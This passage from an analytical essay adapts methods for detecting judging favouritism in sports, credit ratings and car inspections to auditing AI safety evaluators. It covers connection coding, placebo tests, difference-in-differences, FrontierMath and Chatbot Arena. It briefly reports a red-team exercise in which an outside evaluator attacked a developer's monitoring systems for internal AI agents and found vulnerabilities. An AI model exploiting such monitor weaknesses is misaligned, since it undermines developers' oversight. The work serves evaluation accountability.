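Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, fitted an equation of this kind to 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs in freeski halfpipe, where judges score each run from 0 to 100. They gave each judge a new leniency constant every season, because judges can become stricter or more generous over time. Before the ski federation began dropping the highest and lowest marks, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did (standard error 0.119). That is about a sixth of the standard deviation of judges' marks for a single run.

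Krumer and colleagues also made a simpler check. On a panel of five, an unbiased judge should give a compatriot the panel's highest mark 20% of the time. Judges did so 28% of the time. An auditor could make the same count for AI evaluators in a spreadsheet, but the count does not separate favouritism from leniency, since a generous judge often gives the highest mark to everyone.

*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 34 empirical studies of judges favouring compatriots and found that 17 did not account for leniency. In studies that reported the bias in comparable units, it ranged from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of judges' marks for the same performance. This is smaller than ordinary disagreement between judges, so the bias would be very hard to spot in a single verdict.

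One leniency constant per evaluator may not be enough. *Reliability of AI Agents* looked at human reviewers scoring recordings of an AI agent.

According to *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variation in one set of scores, and adding a constant for each reviewer raised the share explained to 16.2%. Reviewers differed in strictness on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on recorded events, such as whether the video froze. A reviewer could also be strict on one type of question and lenient on another. Suppose A is lenient on questions of degree, and that most of its items for X are of this type while most of its items for Y and Z involve recorded events. A's leniency would then look like favouritism towards X, unless the auditor gave A a separate constant for each type of item.

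Automated graders also need a separate constant for each scoring protocol. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the protocol shifted the average scores of four AI raters by 22 to 46 points out of 100. A shift that large would hide favouritism of 6 points. A new version of a grader should count as a new evaluator, because its strictness may have changed.

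### Own-country bias in figure skating

Until the early 2000s, figure-skating judges gave each performance two marks of up to 6.0, one for technical merit and one for artistic impression. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites his earlier finding that judges marked compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. The standard deviation among judges marking the same performance averaged 0.35 points for the two marks combined, so the bias was roughly 0.16 points out of 12.

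This comparison uses the other judges as the baseline, so it understates a judge's favouritism if the others favour the skater too. Zitzewitz found that judges from other countries gave a skater higher marks when the skater had a compatriot on the panel, possibly because judges were trading votes. The compatriot's bonus was about three times as large as each of the other judges'.

Suppose a skater's compatriot on a panel of eight judges adds 3 units to the skater's mark and the other seven judges add 1 unit each. Comparing the compatriot with the others gives a bias of 2 units. The panel's average rises by (3 + 7)/8 = 1.25 units, and 30% of that comes from the compatriot. If officials discarded the compatriot's mark, the average would still be 1 unit too high. In the real data, Zitzewitz attributed 70–75% of the skater's total benefit to the other judges.

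### Comparing panels with and without a compatriot

To capture the whole benefit, Zitzewitz compared each skater's scores from panels that included a compatriot with the same skater's scores from panels that did not. The equation is

s = b·j + a + n + e

where s is the panel's score for a performance, and j is 1 if the panel includes a judge from the skater's country and 0 if it does not. The constant a is the skater's usual quality, n is the leniency of that round of the competition, and e is the remaining error. The estimate of interest is b, the number of points a skater gains from having a compatriot on the panel.

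In an invented example, a skater scores 62 in a round with a compatriot on the panel and 58 in a round without one. A second skater, who has no compatriot on either panel, scores 55 and 53. The second skater's scores suggest that the first round was 2 points more generous, so b is 4 − 2 = 2.

This design works even when nobody outside the sport knows which judge gave which mark. The International Skating Union stopped publishing that information after a judging scandal in 2002, but Zitzewitz could still work out which countries had judges on each panel.

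The later data covered 15,159 performances between the 2003–4 and 2008–9 seasons. Having a compatriot on the panel raised a skater's total score by 0.61 points (standard error 0.22) compared with the same skater's other performances that season. The average total was about 59. When Zitzewitz compared performances across all seasons instead, the estimate was 0.31 (standard error 0.19), so the size of the estimate depends partly on how the analysis accounts for skaters improving or declining over the years.

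The design needs much more data than a comparison of individual marks. Skaters perform better on some days than on others, and this variation cancels out only in comparisons of different judges' marks for the same performance. The own-country bias of 0.45 standard deviations was detectable in 20 to 25 performances. But in 2,976 performances from before the scandal, the estimated effect of a compatriot on the panel's total score was 0.053 with a standard error of 0.043, which is not statistically significant.

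Reading b as bias assumes that skaters do not perform better when a compatriot is on the panel. They might, because host countries get more places on the panels at their own events and skaters may do better at home. Controlling for event location reduced the estimates by only about 10%. Skaters may also choose events according to who is judging. Zitzewitz found that weaker skaters were slightly more likely to enter events with a compatriot judge. If skaters in poor form enter only when they expect a friendly panel, the estimate of b will be too low.

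### Placebo outcomes and placebo connections

A *placebo outcome* is a result that the suspected bias should not affect but that would change if a competing explanation were true. Skating's later scoring system has two: the base value, which a formula sets to reflect the difficulty of a programme's jumps and spins, and the fixed deductions that officials make for obvious faults such as falls. If skaters attempted harder programmes or fell less often when a compatriot was judging, these parts of the score would change too.

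| Part of the score | Effect of a compatriot on the panel | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Deductions | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Judges' marks for execution | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Judges' marks for five aspects of overall quality (sum) | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Only the parts of the score that depended on judges' opinions rose. The base value result is less conclusive than it looks, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.26. The deductions result is much more precise and makes it unlikely that skaters were making noticeably fewer obvious mistakes.

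Zitzewitz also tested a *placebo connection*, a link that should not affect scores. He checked whether skaters scored higher when more of the judges shared the first letter of their first or last name, controlling for nationality because compatriots are more likely to share initials. A positive result would have suggested that the method produces false positives. He found no effect, and the standard errors were about half those for nationality, so he would probably have detected an effect as large as the compatriot effect.

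If the effect is favouritism, it should also be larger where judges have more discretion. In ice dance, which has less emphasis on jumps, a compatriot on the panel was worth 0.82 points. The estimates were 0.34 in women's events, 0.33 in pairs and −0.17 in men's events. Under the old system, the estimate was 0.033 for artistic impression and 0.019 for technical merit. The higher estimate for artistic impression fits the theory, but the difference is smaller than either estimate's standard error. Braeunig notes that most claims about subjective marks rest on comparisons like this, without a test of the difference, and that two studies found no significant difference.

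None of these checks can establish which judges are right. Zitzewitz points out that a judge from the skater's country might be correcting an unfair bias against the skater. Judges and athletes from the same country may also have learned to value the same style, an explanation Braeunig (2025) discusses in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*. Zitzewitz doubts that shared taste explains much of the effect, because the effect was nearly as large for execution marks, which depend on technical details such as whether the skater used the correct edge of the blade. Shared taste also doesn't easily explain why judges from other countries became more generous when a skater's compatriot joined the panel.

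### Own-country bias in gymnastics

Heiniger and Mercier had every judge's individual marks, so they could measure bias directly. Their model is

s = c + (μ + β₁ × compatriot + β₂ × rival) × σ(c) + error

where s is the judge's mark, c is the panel median and μ is the judge's leniency. "Compatriot" is 1 if the gymnast comes from the judge's country. "Rival" is 1 if the gymnast finished immediately above or below one of the judge's compatriots. As before, σ(c) is the normal judging error for a routine of that quality, so a β₁ of 0.5 means that judges give compatriots a bonus of half the normal error. The model gives less weight to marks from erratic judges.

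The table shows β₁, with standard errors in brackets.

| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 (0.03) | 0.68 (0.11) |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.19) |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 (0.04) | 0.55 (0.13) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 (0.07) | 0.50 (0.15) |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.08 (0.27) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.12) |

Heiniger and Mercier concluded from the larger bias in finals that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". But normal judging error is smaller for better routines, so the same bonus in points amounts to more standard deviations. In men's artistic events, a bias of 0.43 standard deviations for a routine that deserves 8.0 and a bias of 0.68 for a finalist who deserves 9.0 are both worth about 0.10 points. Judges may therefore be giving compatriots about a tenth of a point in every round. That is still serious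 in a final, where it can decide a medal. An auditor of AI evaluators should report favouritism both in points and relative to normal error, because one can rise while the other stays the same.

The estimates for acrobatic gymnastics and trampoline are precise enough to rule out a bias as large as the one in men's artistic events, at least across all gymnasts. For acrobatic finalists, the standard error is too large to conclude anything. These results also make the positive findings more credible, since the method does not detect favouritism everywhere.

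Heiniger and Mercier found no significant marking down of rivals in any discipline. According to Braeunig's review, the 2021 journal version of the research did find some in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but only 5–7% of a standard deviation.

A group's average can be misleading about its members. South Korean judges in men's artistic gymnastics had an average bias of 0.71 and Dutch judges an average of −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges. A few judges had biases two or three times the normal judging error. Some of them may only have disagreed with the panel on one or two routines, so Heiniger and Mercier advised the federation to review those performances.

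Finally, they checked whether the bias changed any results. Removing compatriots' marks changed the ranking in 42% of the all-around finals, but changed the medallists in only one final. An auditor can do the same with AI evaluations by removing the connected evaluators' scores and checking whether any model crosses a safety threshold.

### Coding a connection to an AI developer

Dependence on an AI developer is harder to code than nationality because it takes several forms and varies in degree. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a spectrum from first-party evaluation, which the developer does in-house, through second-party evaluation under contract, to independent third-party evaluation. The auditor can start with these three types but should treat them as separate categories. Coding them as 2, 1 and 0 would assume that the difference between independent and contracted evaluation has the same effect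 as the difference between contracted and in-house evaluation.

The spectrum also misses some forms of dependence. An evaluator that takes no fees but relies on a developer for access would count as independent. Yet according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, frontier companies control the terms of an outside evaluation whether they pay for it or merely agree to it. The register therefore needs separate columns for fees, access, staff, ownership and other links.

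*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators can face a conflict of interest when they sell other services to a developer, even if they assess its models for free. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions covering access, outcome-dependent pay and recusal. An auditor could also record whether an evaluator sold the developer other services, whether its pay depended on its findings, and whether staff with a conflict stepped aside.

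With enough data, the auditor can estimate a separate β for each type of connection. With less data, the auditor has to combine types, and defining "connected" too broadly dilutes the estimate. If evaluators who depend on fees add 6 points, but half the pairs coded as connected have links that make no difference, the estimate will be about 3. Defining it too narrowly leaves biased pairs in the comparison group, where the auditor may mistake their favouritism for general leniency.

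Connections can also vary in degree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar AI judges were to the models they scored. It used regression to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the models' accuracy on questions with known answers. Both effects were significant for every judge, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the coefficients were 0.59 for similarity and 0.51 for accuracy. Judges therefore scored models like themselves higher even after controlling for accuracy, though similar models may have had other merits that the answer key did not measure.

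### Hidden scores in AI evaluations

The skating design could help when a report combines several evaluators' scores without revealing who gave which. An auditor would compare the same model's results from groups with and without a connected evaluator.

There may be too little data to measure favouritism this way. Skaters in Zitzewitz's later sample gave about ten performances each, whereas a frontier model may receive only a few outside assessments before its successor replaces it. The auditor could pool all of a developer's models, but would then be assuming that each new model is as safe as the last.

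The assumption about quality is also harder to defend. In skating, countries received places on panels roughly in proportion to how many performances their skaters gave. AI developers, as Adan and colleagues note, decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A developer might invite a friendly evaluator only when it expects a good result, which would make that evaluator look generous. Or it might bring in its closest partners for the models that worry it most, which would make those partners look harsh.

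### Placebo outcomes for AI evaluators

The natural placebo for AI evaluators is a score fixed by an answer key, such as the number of multiple-choice questions a model answered correctly or whether it retrieved a hidden file from a target computer. The auditor runs the same regression on these scores and on scores that depend on judgement. *Reliability of AI Agents* found that reviewers hardly differed on recorded events, which suggests that scores of the first kind leave little room for leniency.

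Suppose connected evaluators score a developer's models 6 points higher on judged items but no higher on answer-key items. Favouritism is then a plausible explanation, although a shared view of what counts as dangerous would produce the same pattern. If the gap is 6 points on judged items and 5 on answer-key items, most of it probably comes from how the evaluators ran the tests. They may have used a different version of the model or a smaller computing budget.

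Unlike a skating judge, who cannot change how many jumps a skater attempts, an AI evaluator can influence how many hacking tasks a model completes. An evaluator who wants a model to look safe could give it poor tools or stop the test early, and the resulting low score would still be correct according to the answer key. A gap on answer-key items therefore does not rule out favouritism by the evaluator.

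Separating running the tests from grading them helps to find the source of the gap. If connected and unconnected evaluators grade the same stored transcripts, any difference must come from the grading. If each evaluator runs the model afresh and uses the same answer key, any difference must come from how the test was run or from chance.

The auditor can also easily create placebo connections by randomly reassigning each evaluator's connections to developers. The auditor then reruns the regression and repeats the process many times. If the placebo connections often produce an estimate as large as the real connections do, the real estimate is weak evidence of favouritism.

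### Access and expertise as confounders

A confounder is something that affects the scores and tends to accompany a connection, so its effect shows up as favouritism in the regression. For AI evaluators, the most troublesome confounder is probably access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Evaluators who could test Anthropic's models only through an external interface had little chance of finding them. Deep access can therefore make a connected evaluator look harsh, but it can also make one look lenient, if the evaluator learns from inside the company that a safeguard blocks some apparent danger.

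METR has access but receives no fees, so an auditor can try to separate the effects of the two. The cleanest comparison is between paid and unpaid evaluators who had the same access to the same model. Recording only whether evaluators were "embedded" is too crude for this comparison, because embedded evaluators' access can be limited. For example, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

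Expertise is another confounder. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessments can supplement developers' own expertise, so a developer may hire specialists in the risks that concern it most. Suppose evaluator A in the invented table is a biologist and the other three are generalists. The generalists give X 73 because they mistake harmless textbook answers for dangerous ones. A recognises that the answers are harmless and correctly gives X 82. The favouritism estimate is still 6 points, but it now measures the generalists' mistakes.

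If A has also assessed the biological risks of unconnected models, the auditor can check whether A disagrees with the generalists in the same way there. If so, a separate leniency constant for A's work in biology would remove the effect. This does not work if A's expertise is specific to X, perhaps because A has tested every earlier version and knows how its safeguards behave. A then has special knowledge and a connection in exactly the same cases, so no regression on existing scores can separate their effects. The auditor would have to find unconnected specialists, give them time to learn how X works, and ask them to grade the same transcripts.

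## Testing whether payment changes the verdict

An evaluator's income can change while its expertise stays the same. If its scores for a developer rise soon after that developer starts paying it, its existing expertise can't explain the rise.

Other things change over time too, so the auditor also needs an evaluator whose income stayed the same. Suppose that evaluator A gives a developer's models an average of 70 in the year before the developer starts paying A, and 80 in the year after. Evaluator B, which receives nothing from the developer in either year, gives the same models 68 and then 74. The estimated effect of payment is

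effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (80 − 70) − (74 − 68) = 4

B's scores rose by 6 points, which suggests that the models improved or the tests became easier. A's scores rose by 4 points more than B's. This is another difference in differences, using two periods instead of two groups of developers.

The estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the payment, A's scores would have changed by as much as B's did. A and B can start at different levels, because a constant difference in leniency cancels out. The auditor cannot observe what A would have done without the payment, but can check whether the gap between A's and B's scores was steady in earlier years. If the gap had already been growing by 2 points a year, only 2 of the 4 points could be attributed to the payment.

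A steady gap in earlier years supports the conclusion that payment caused the 4 points, but doesn't prove it. If the developer also gave A deeper access on the day the contract began, the access could be the cause.

### Standard and Poor's switch in 1974

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year delay to test whether S&P's ratings rose once issuers paid for them.

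Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers, then rose until the two agencies no longer differed. They report that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

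Moody's charged issuers throughout these years, so its ratings may have been too generous all along. The comparison is still valid as long as that generosity stayed constant. If Moody's became more generous in 1974 because S&P had started competing for the same customers, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had relaxed its standards that year for some unrelated reason, other bonds' ratings would probably have risen too.

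The comparison cannot show which ratings were right, because investors have interests of their own. In the study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings shifted with their investor client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. S&P may therefore have been too harsh before 1974 and about right afterwards.

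### Checking ratings against defaults

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compared ratings with later defaults. After Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors still paid. This suggests that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues found came from better information. Issuers may be more willing to share financial information with an agency they pay.

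Both findings could be true. An agency that learns more about its customers can become better at ranking them while also rating them all slightly higher. An auditor could test for this by comparing default rates among bonds with the same rating. Suppose that 2% of the bonds an agency rated BBB (a middling grade) defaulted before it changed its fees and 3% afterwards, while the figure for a comparison agency stayed at 2%. The agency's BBB would have become easier to get, even if its ratings now ranked bonds better.

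Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, considered the same defence in a case involving ownership instead of fees. Two shareholders together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated the bonds of important companies in which these shareholders had invested more favourably than S&P did, and the difference grew with the size and length of the investment. Better information at Moody's did not explain the difference.

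The standard reply is that reputation keeps raters honest, because an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee is worth losing it (*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*). *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that reputation keeps ratings sound whether issuers or investors pay. It blames distorted ratings more on regulators, who use ratings to set rules such as banks' capital requirements.

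*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities that contributed to the financial crisis. Reputation is likely to restrain AI evaluators less than rating agencies, because customers can only punish errors they find out about. Bonds default often enough to expose a careless rater, but serious AI incidents are rare and may be hard to trace to a lenient report.

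### Car inspections in New York

Customers can influence an evaluator without paying it a bribe or even a higher fee. In New York State, private garages carry out compulsory emissions tests at a price set by the state, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so a garage with one more rival passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

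The motive was repeat business. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars. Inspectors earned almost nothing beyond their hourly wages, and earlier undercover operations had found relatively few bribes.

Bennett and colleagues compared places and not periods, so perhaps garages with many neighbours simply tested cleaner cars. Controlling for mileage, age, make, model and neighbourhood left the estimate slightly higher, at 0.09 points. Three further checks also point to leniency:

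- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages.
- Mechanics can erase a car's record of faults, but this leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from 1996–2000 and only one for newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each nearby rival added about 0.25 points to the pass rate of older cars and almost nothing to that of newer ones.
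- Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to switch garages. Competition had no significant effect on their pass rates.

Cleaner cars might explain one of these results but would struggle to explain all three.

Garages in their first year responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers and could not attract any by cutting prices. New AI evaluators may be in a similar position, since they need clients more than established evaluators do. If developers choose who tests them, adding evaluators could make verdicts more lenient. An auditor could check whether existing evaluators give higher scores when a competitor starts covering the same type of risk. Government institutes, which don't compete for developers' business, could serve the role that the police garages did.

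### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. It measures capability rather than safety, but it is probably the best-documented case of a developer paying for a test of its own models.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company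 was the sponsor.

Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath at its launch, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Readers then learned that OpenAI had most of the answers, which gave them good reason to question the score. In a reply to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

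The affair shows that a funder had privileged access to a test and that the public learned of it late, but not that Epoch scored OpenAI's models generously. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reported that Epoch's own test of o3 gave about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computation or a different subset of problems.

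A before-and-after comparison is impossible because OpenAI was involved before Epoch had scored any models on the finished benchmark. But if OpenAI's models benefited from its access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the held-out problems.

| Model and problem set | Problems with solutions at OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
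| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of overfitting in the first row's results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences as statistically significant.

These results are reassuring, but the evidence is weak. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems and Epoch held out the other 53, so the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points. A test this small would miss a true 10-point advantage about three times in four. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others. Running other developers' models on both sets would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of access. If those models scored 40 points lower on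 the problems OpenAI had access to than on the held-out ones, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 30 points lower, access might have raised its score by 10 points.

The answer key was also unreliable. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026, and the scores in the table predate those corrections. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now carries a standing notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

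### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores, much as chess rating systems do with game results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many private variants of a model before publishing one. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs in tests between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

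Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even when every vote is honest. Suppose that *N* variants are equally good and that each measured score equals the true quality μ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the highest score is

E[best of *N*] = μ + *a* × σ

where *a* depends only on *N*:

| Variants tested (*N*) | Expected inflation of the best score (*a*) |
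|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

A developer that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score can expect that score to be about two standard deviations too high. The inflation grows slowly as more variants are added, so most of it comes from the first ten.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty was about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, σ is about 11. A 17-point difference between the copies is then unremarkable, and the best of 27 copies would score about 21 points too high.

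LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes both the size of the inflation and the charge of favouritism. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the effect fades as new votes arrive. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere itself.

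The operators have the stronger argument about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much spread the researchers assumed between variants. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in quality, in which case private testing helps a developer find a better model. For example, if true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring of 27 variants will score about 28 points above average, with half of that due to better quality and half to luck.

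The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss, because a rule that is formally open to everyone still favours developers who know about it and have many variants to test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI also each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which could help them train models to please its voters. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to the Arena.

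None of this proves that the scoring was biased. The voters did not know which company's model they were judging, and the same formula converted everyone's votes into scores. New votes can help identify the cause of a high score. If the score is high because of luck in choosing the variant, it should fall as people vote on the published model. If the scoring itself favours the developer, the score will stay high with new votes under the same system, but independent evaluators won't reproduce it. LMArena has said it will mark a developer's scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

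A developer could ask five honest evaluators for a safety score and publish only the highest. If the evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the published score will be about 9 points too high on average. An auditor who sees only the published report cannot detect the selection, so the record must include every evaluation that the developer commissioned, published or not.

### A test for AI evaluators

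Economists assigned a change in pay at random to pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, but an auditor of AI evaluators will usually have to rely on changes in income that happen anyway. The regression is

score = constant for evaluator and developer + quality of item + β × paid + error

where "paid" is 1 for an evaluator's scores of a developer's models while that developer is paying it, and 0 otherwise. Each pair of evaluator and developer has its own constant, which absorbs any fondness that was there from the start. β therefore measures only the change that comes with payment.

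The auditor needs item-level scores from before and after the change, and scores for the same items from evaluators whose income did not change. An evaluator who hopes for a contract may grade more leniently during negotiations, and counting those months as "before" would make the effect look too small. In addition to the start and end dates in the register, the auditor should therefore record when talks began, when money first arrived, and any change in access, staff or grading instructions.

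OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors could serve as the dividing date for a before-and-after comparison. One of the four, METR, takes no money from frontier developers, so if the other agreements include fees, its scores could help separate the effect of payment from the effect of access. The auditor should collect the assessors' earlier judgements of OpenAI's models now, while the transcripts still exist.

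Such a test needs a lot of data. With a standard deviation of 8 points and 16 scores in each of the four groups (two evaluators, before and after), the standard error is 4 points, and the test would miss a true effect of 6 points about two times in three. Detecting that effect 80% of the time would take about 56 scores in each group. Even 500 scores from one evaluator cover only one change of income, so anything else that changed there at the same time could explain a shift in its scores. Scores from several evaluators who began taking fees in different months would be much better evidence.

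Payment can also raise scores without making the evaluator more lenient. The ICLR blog post *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses companies such as Scale AI that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. In a simulation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 51% of comparisons, while Claude preferred the same model in 39%. A client's new models may therefore score higher because they have learned the evaluator's tastes. To distinguish this from leniency, the auditor can have the evaluator re-grade answers from models that predate the contract. Those scores would rise if the evaluator had become more lenient, but not if the new models had only learned its tastes.

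### Friendly evaluators and softened ones

A developer can hire an evaluator who already favours it, or an evaluator can become more lenient after being hired. Readers of the published report see the same generous score either way. The table below uses invented data, and each number is an evaluator's average score minus the average that independent evaluators gave the same models.

| What happened | Paying developer, before | Paying developer, after | Other developers, before | Other developers, after |
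|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chose an evaluator who already favoured it | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The evaluator softened after payment | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer chose an evaluator after one lucky report | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The evaluator was lenient towards every potential client | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When a developer hires an evaluator who already favoured it, β is zero even though the developer gains 6 points. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the earlier scores of the evaluators the developer hired with those of the evaluators it passed over.

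If the developer hired an evaluator because of one score that was high by chance, the next score will probably be lower, making β negative. If that drop were 6 points, an evaluator who softened by 6 points after being hired would appear not to have changed. The auditor can remove most of this problem by leaving out the report that led to the contract and using older reports as the "before" period.

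An evaluator who wants everybody's business may be lenient towards every potential client, like the garages in New York. Payment then doesn't change the verdict, and the leniency shows up only in comparison with evaluators whom no developer can hire. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, cites ample evidence that rating agencies inflate ratings to win business from issuers who shop around, but doubts that removing issuers' payments would by itself make ratings more accurate.

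The end of a contract offers another test, since an evaluator who became lenient for money should then become stricter. But a developer may cancel a contract because the evaluator has already become stricter, so expiry on a date fixed in advance is better evidence than early cancellation by the developer.

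## Finding signs of a deal in thresholds, stakes and returned favours

An auditor can compare verdicts before and after a payment only if the payment is on record. If the deal is secret, the auditor has to look for its effects in the results, and the best place to look is where a small change in a result brings a large benefit.

Suppose a model scoring 50% on a test of hacking ability needs costly safeguards before release, while a model scoring 49% needs none. The developer gains little from a score of 20% rather than 21%, but a great deal from 49% rather than 50%. An evaluator who trades favours will therefore tend to do so near 50%, where there is no reason to expect honest errors to cluster.

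### The eighth win in sumo

In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt looked for this kind of concentration in professional sumo. Wrestlers in the top divisions fight 15 bouts per tournament, one a day. Those with eight or more wins rise in the rankings, which determine their pay, and those with seven or fewer fall. An extra win is usually worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. One place is worth very roughly $3,000 a year.

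Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets an opponent who already has eight wins, and each has an even chance of winning. If the opponent loses on purpose, he gives up half of three places on average, or about $4,500 a year. The first wrestler gains half of 11 places, or about $16,500 a year. Any payment between these amounts leaves both better off, as long as nobody finds out.

Records of about 32,000 bouts from January 1989 to January 2000 show a clear excess of wrestlers with eight wins. The last column of the table gives the figures expected if every bout were a coin toss.

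| Wins in the tournament | Actual share of wrestlers | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| 7 | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| 8 | 26.0% | 19.6% |
| 9 | 16.2% | 15.3% |

Duggan and Levitt then compared how wrestlers did when they needed a win with how they did against the same opponents at other times. On the last day, wrestlers with exactly seven wins won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, so a wrestler who otherwise had an even chance would have won about 75% of the time. The excess for wrestlers who could still reach or miss eight wins was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no significant excess on day 11. Fixing a match turns an even chance into a certain win, which adds 50 points. If fixing explains all of the 25-point excess, wrestlers fixed about half of these last-day matches.

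### Cheating or trying harder

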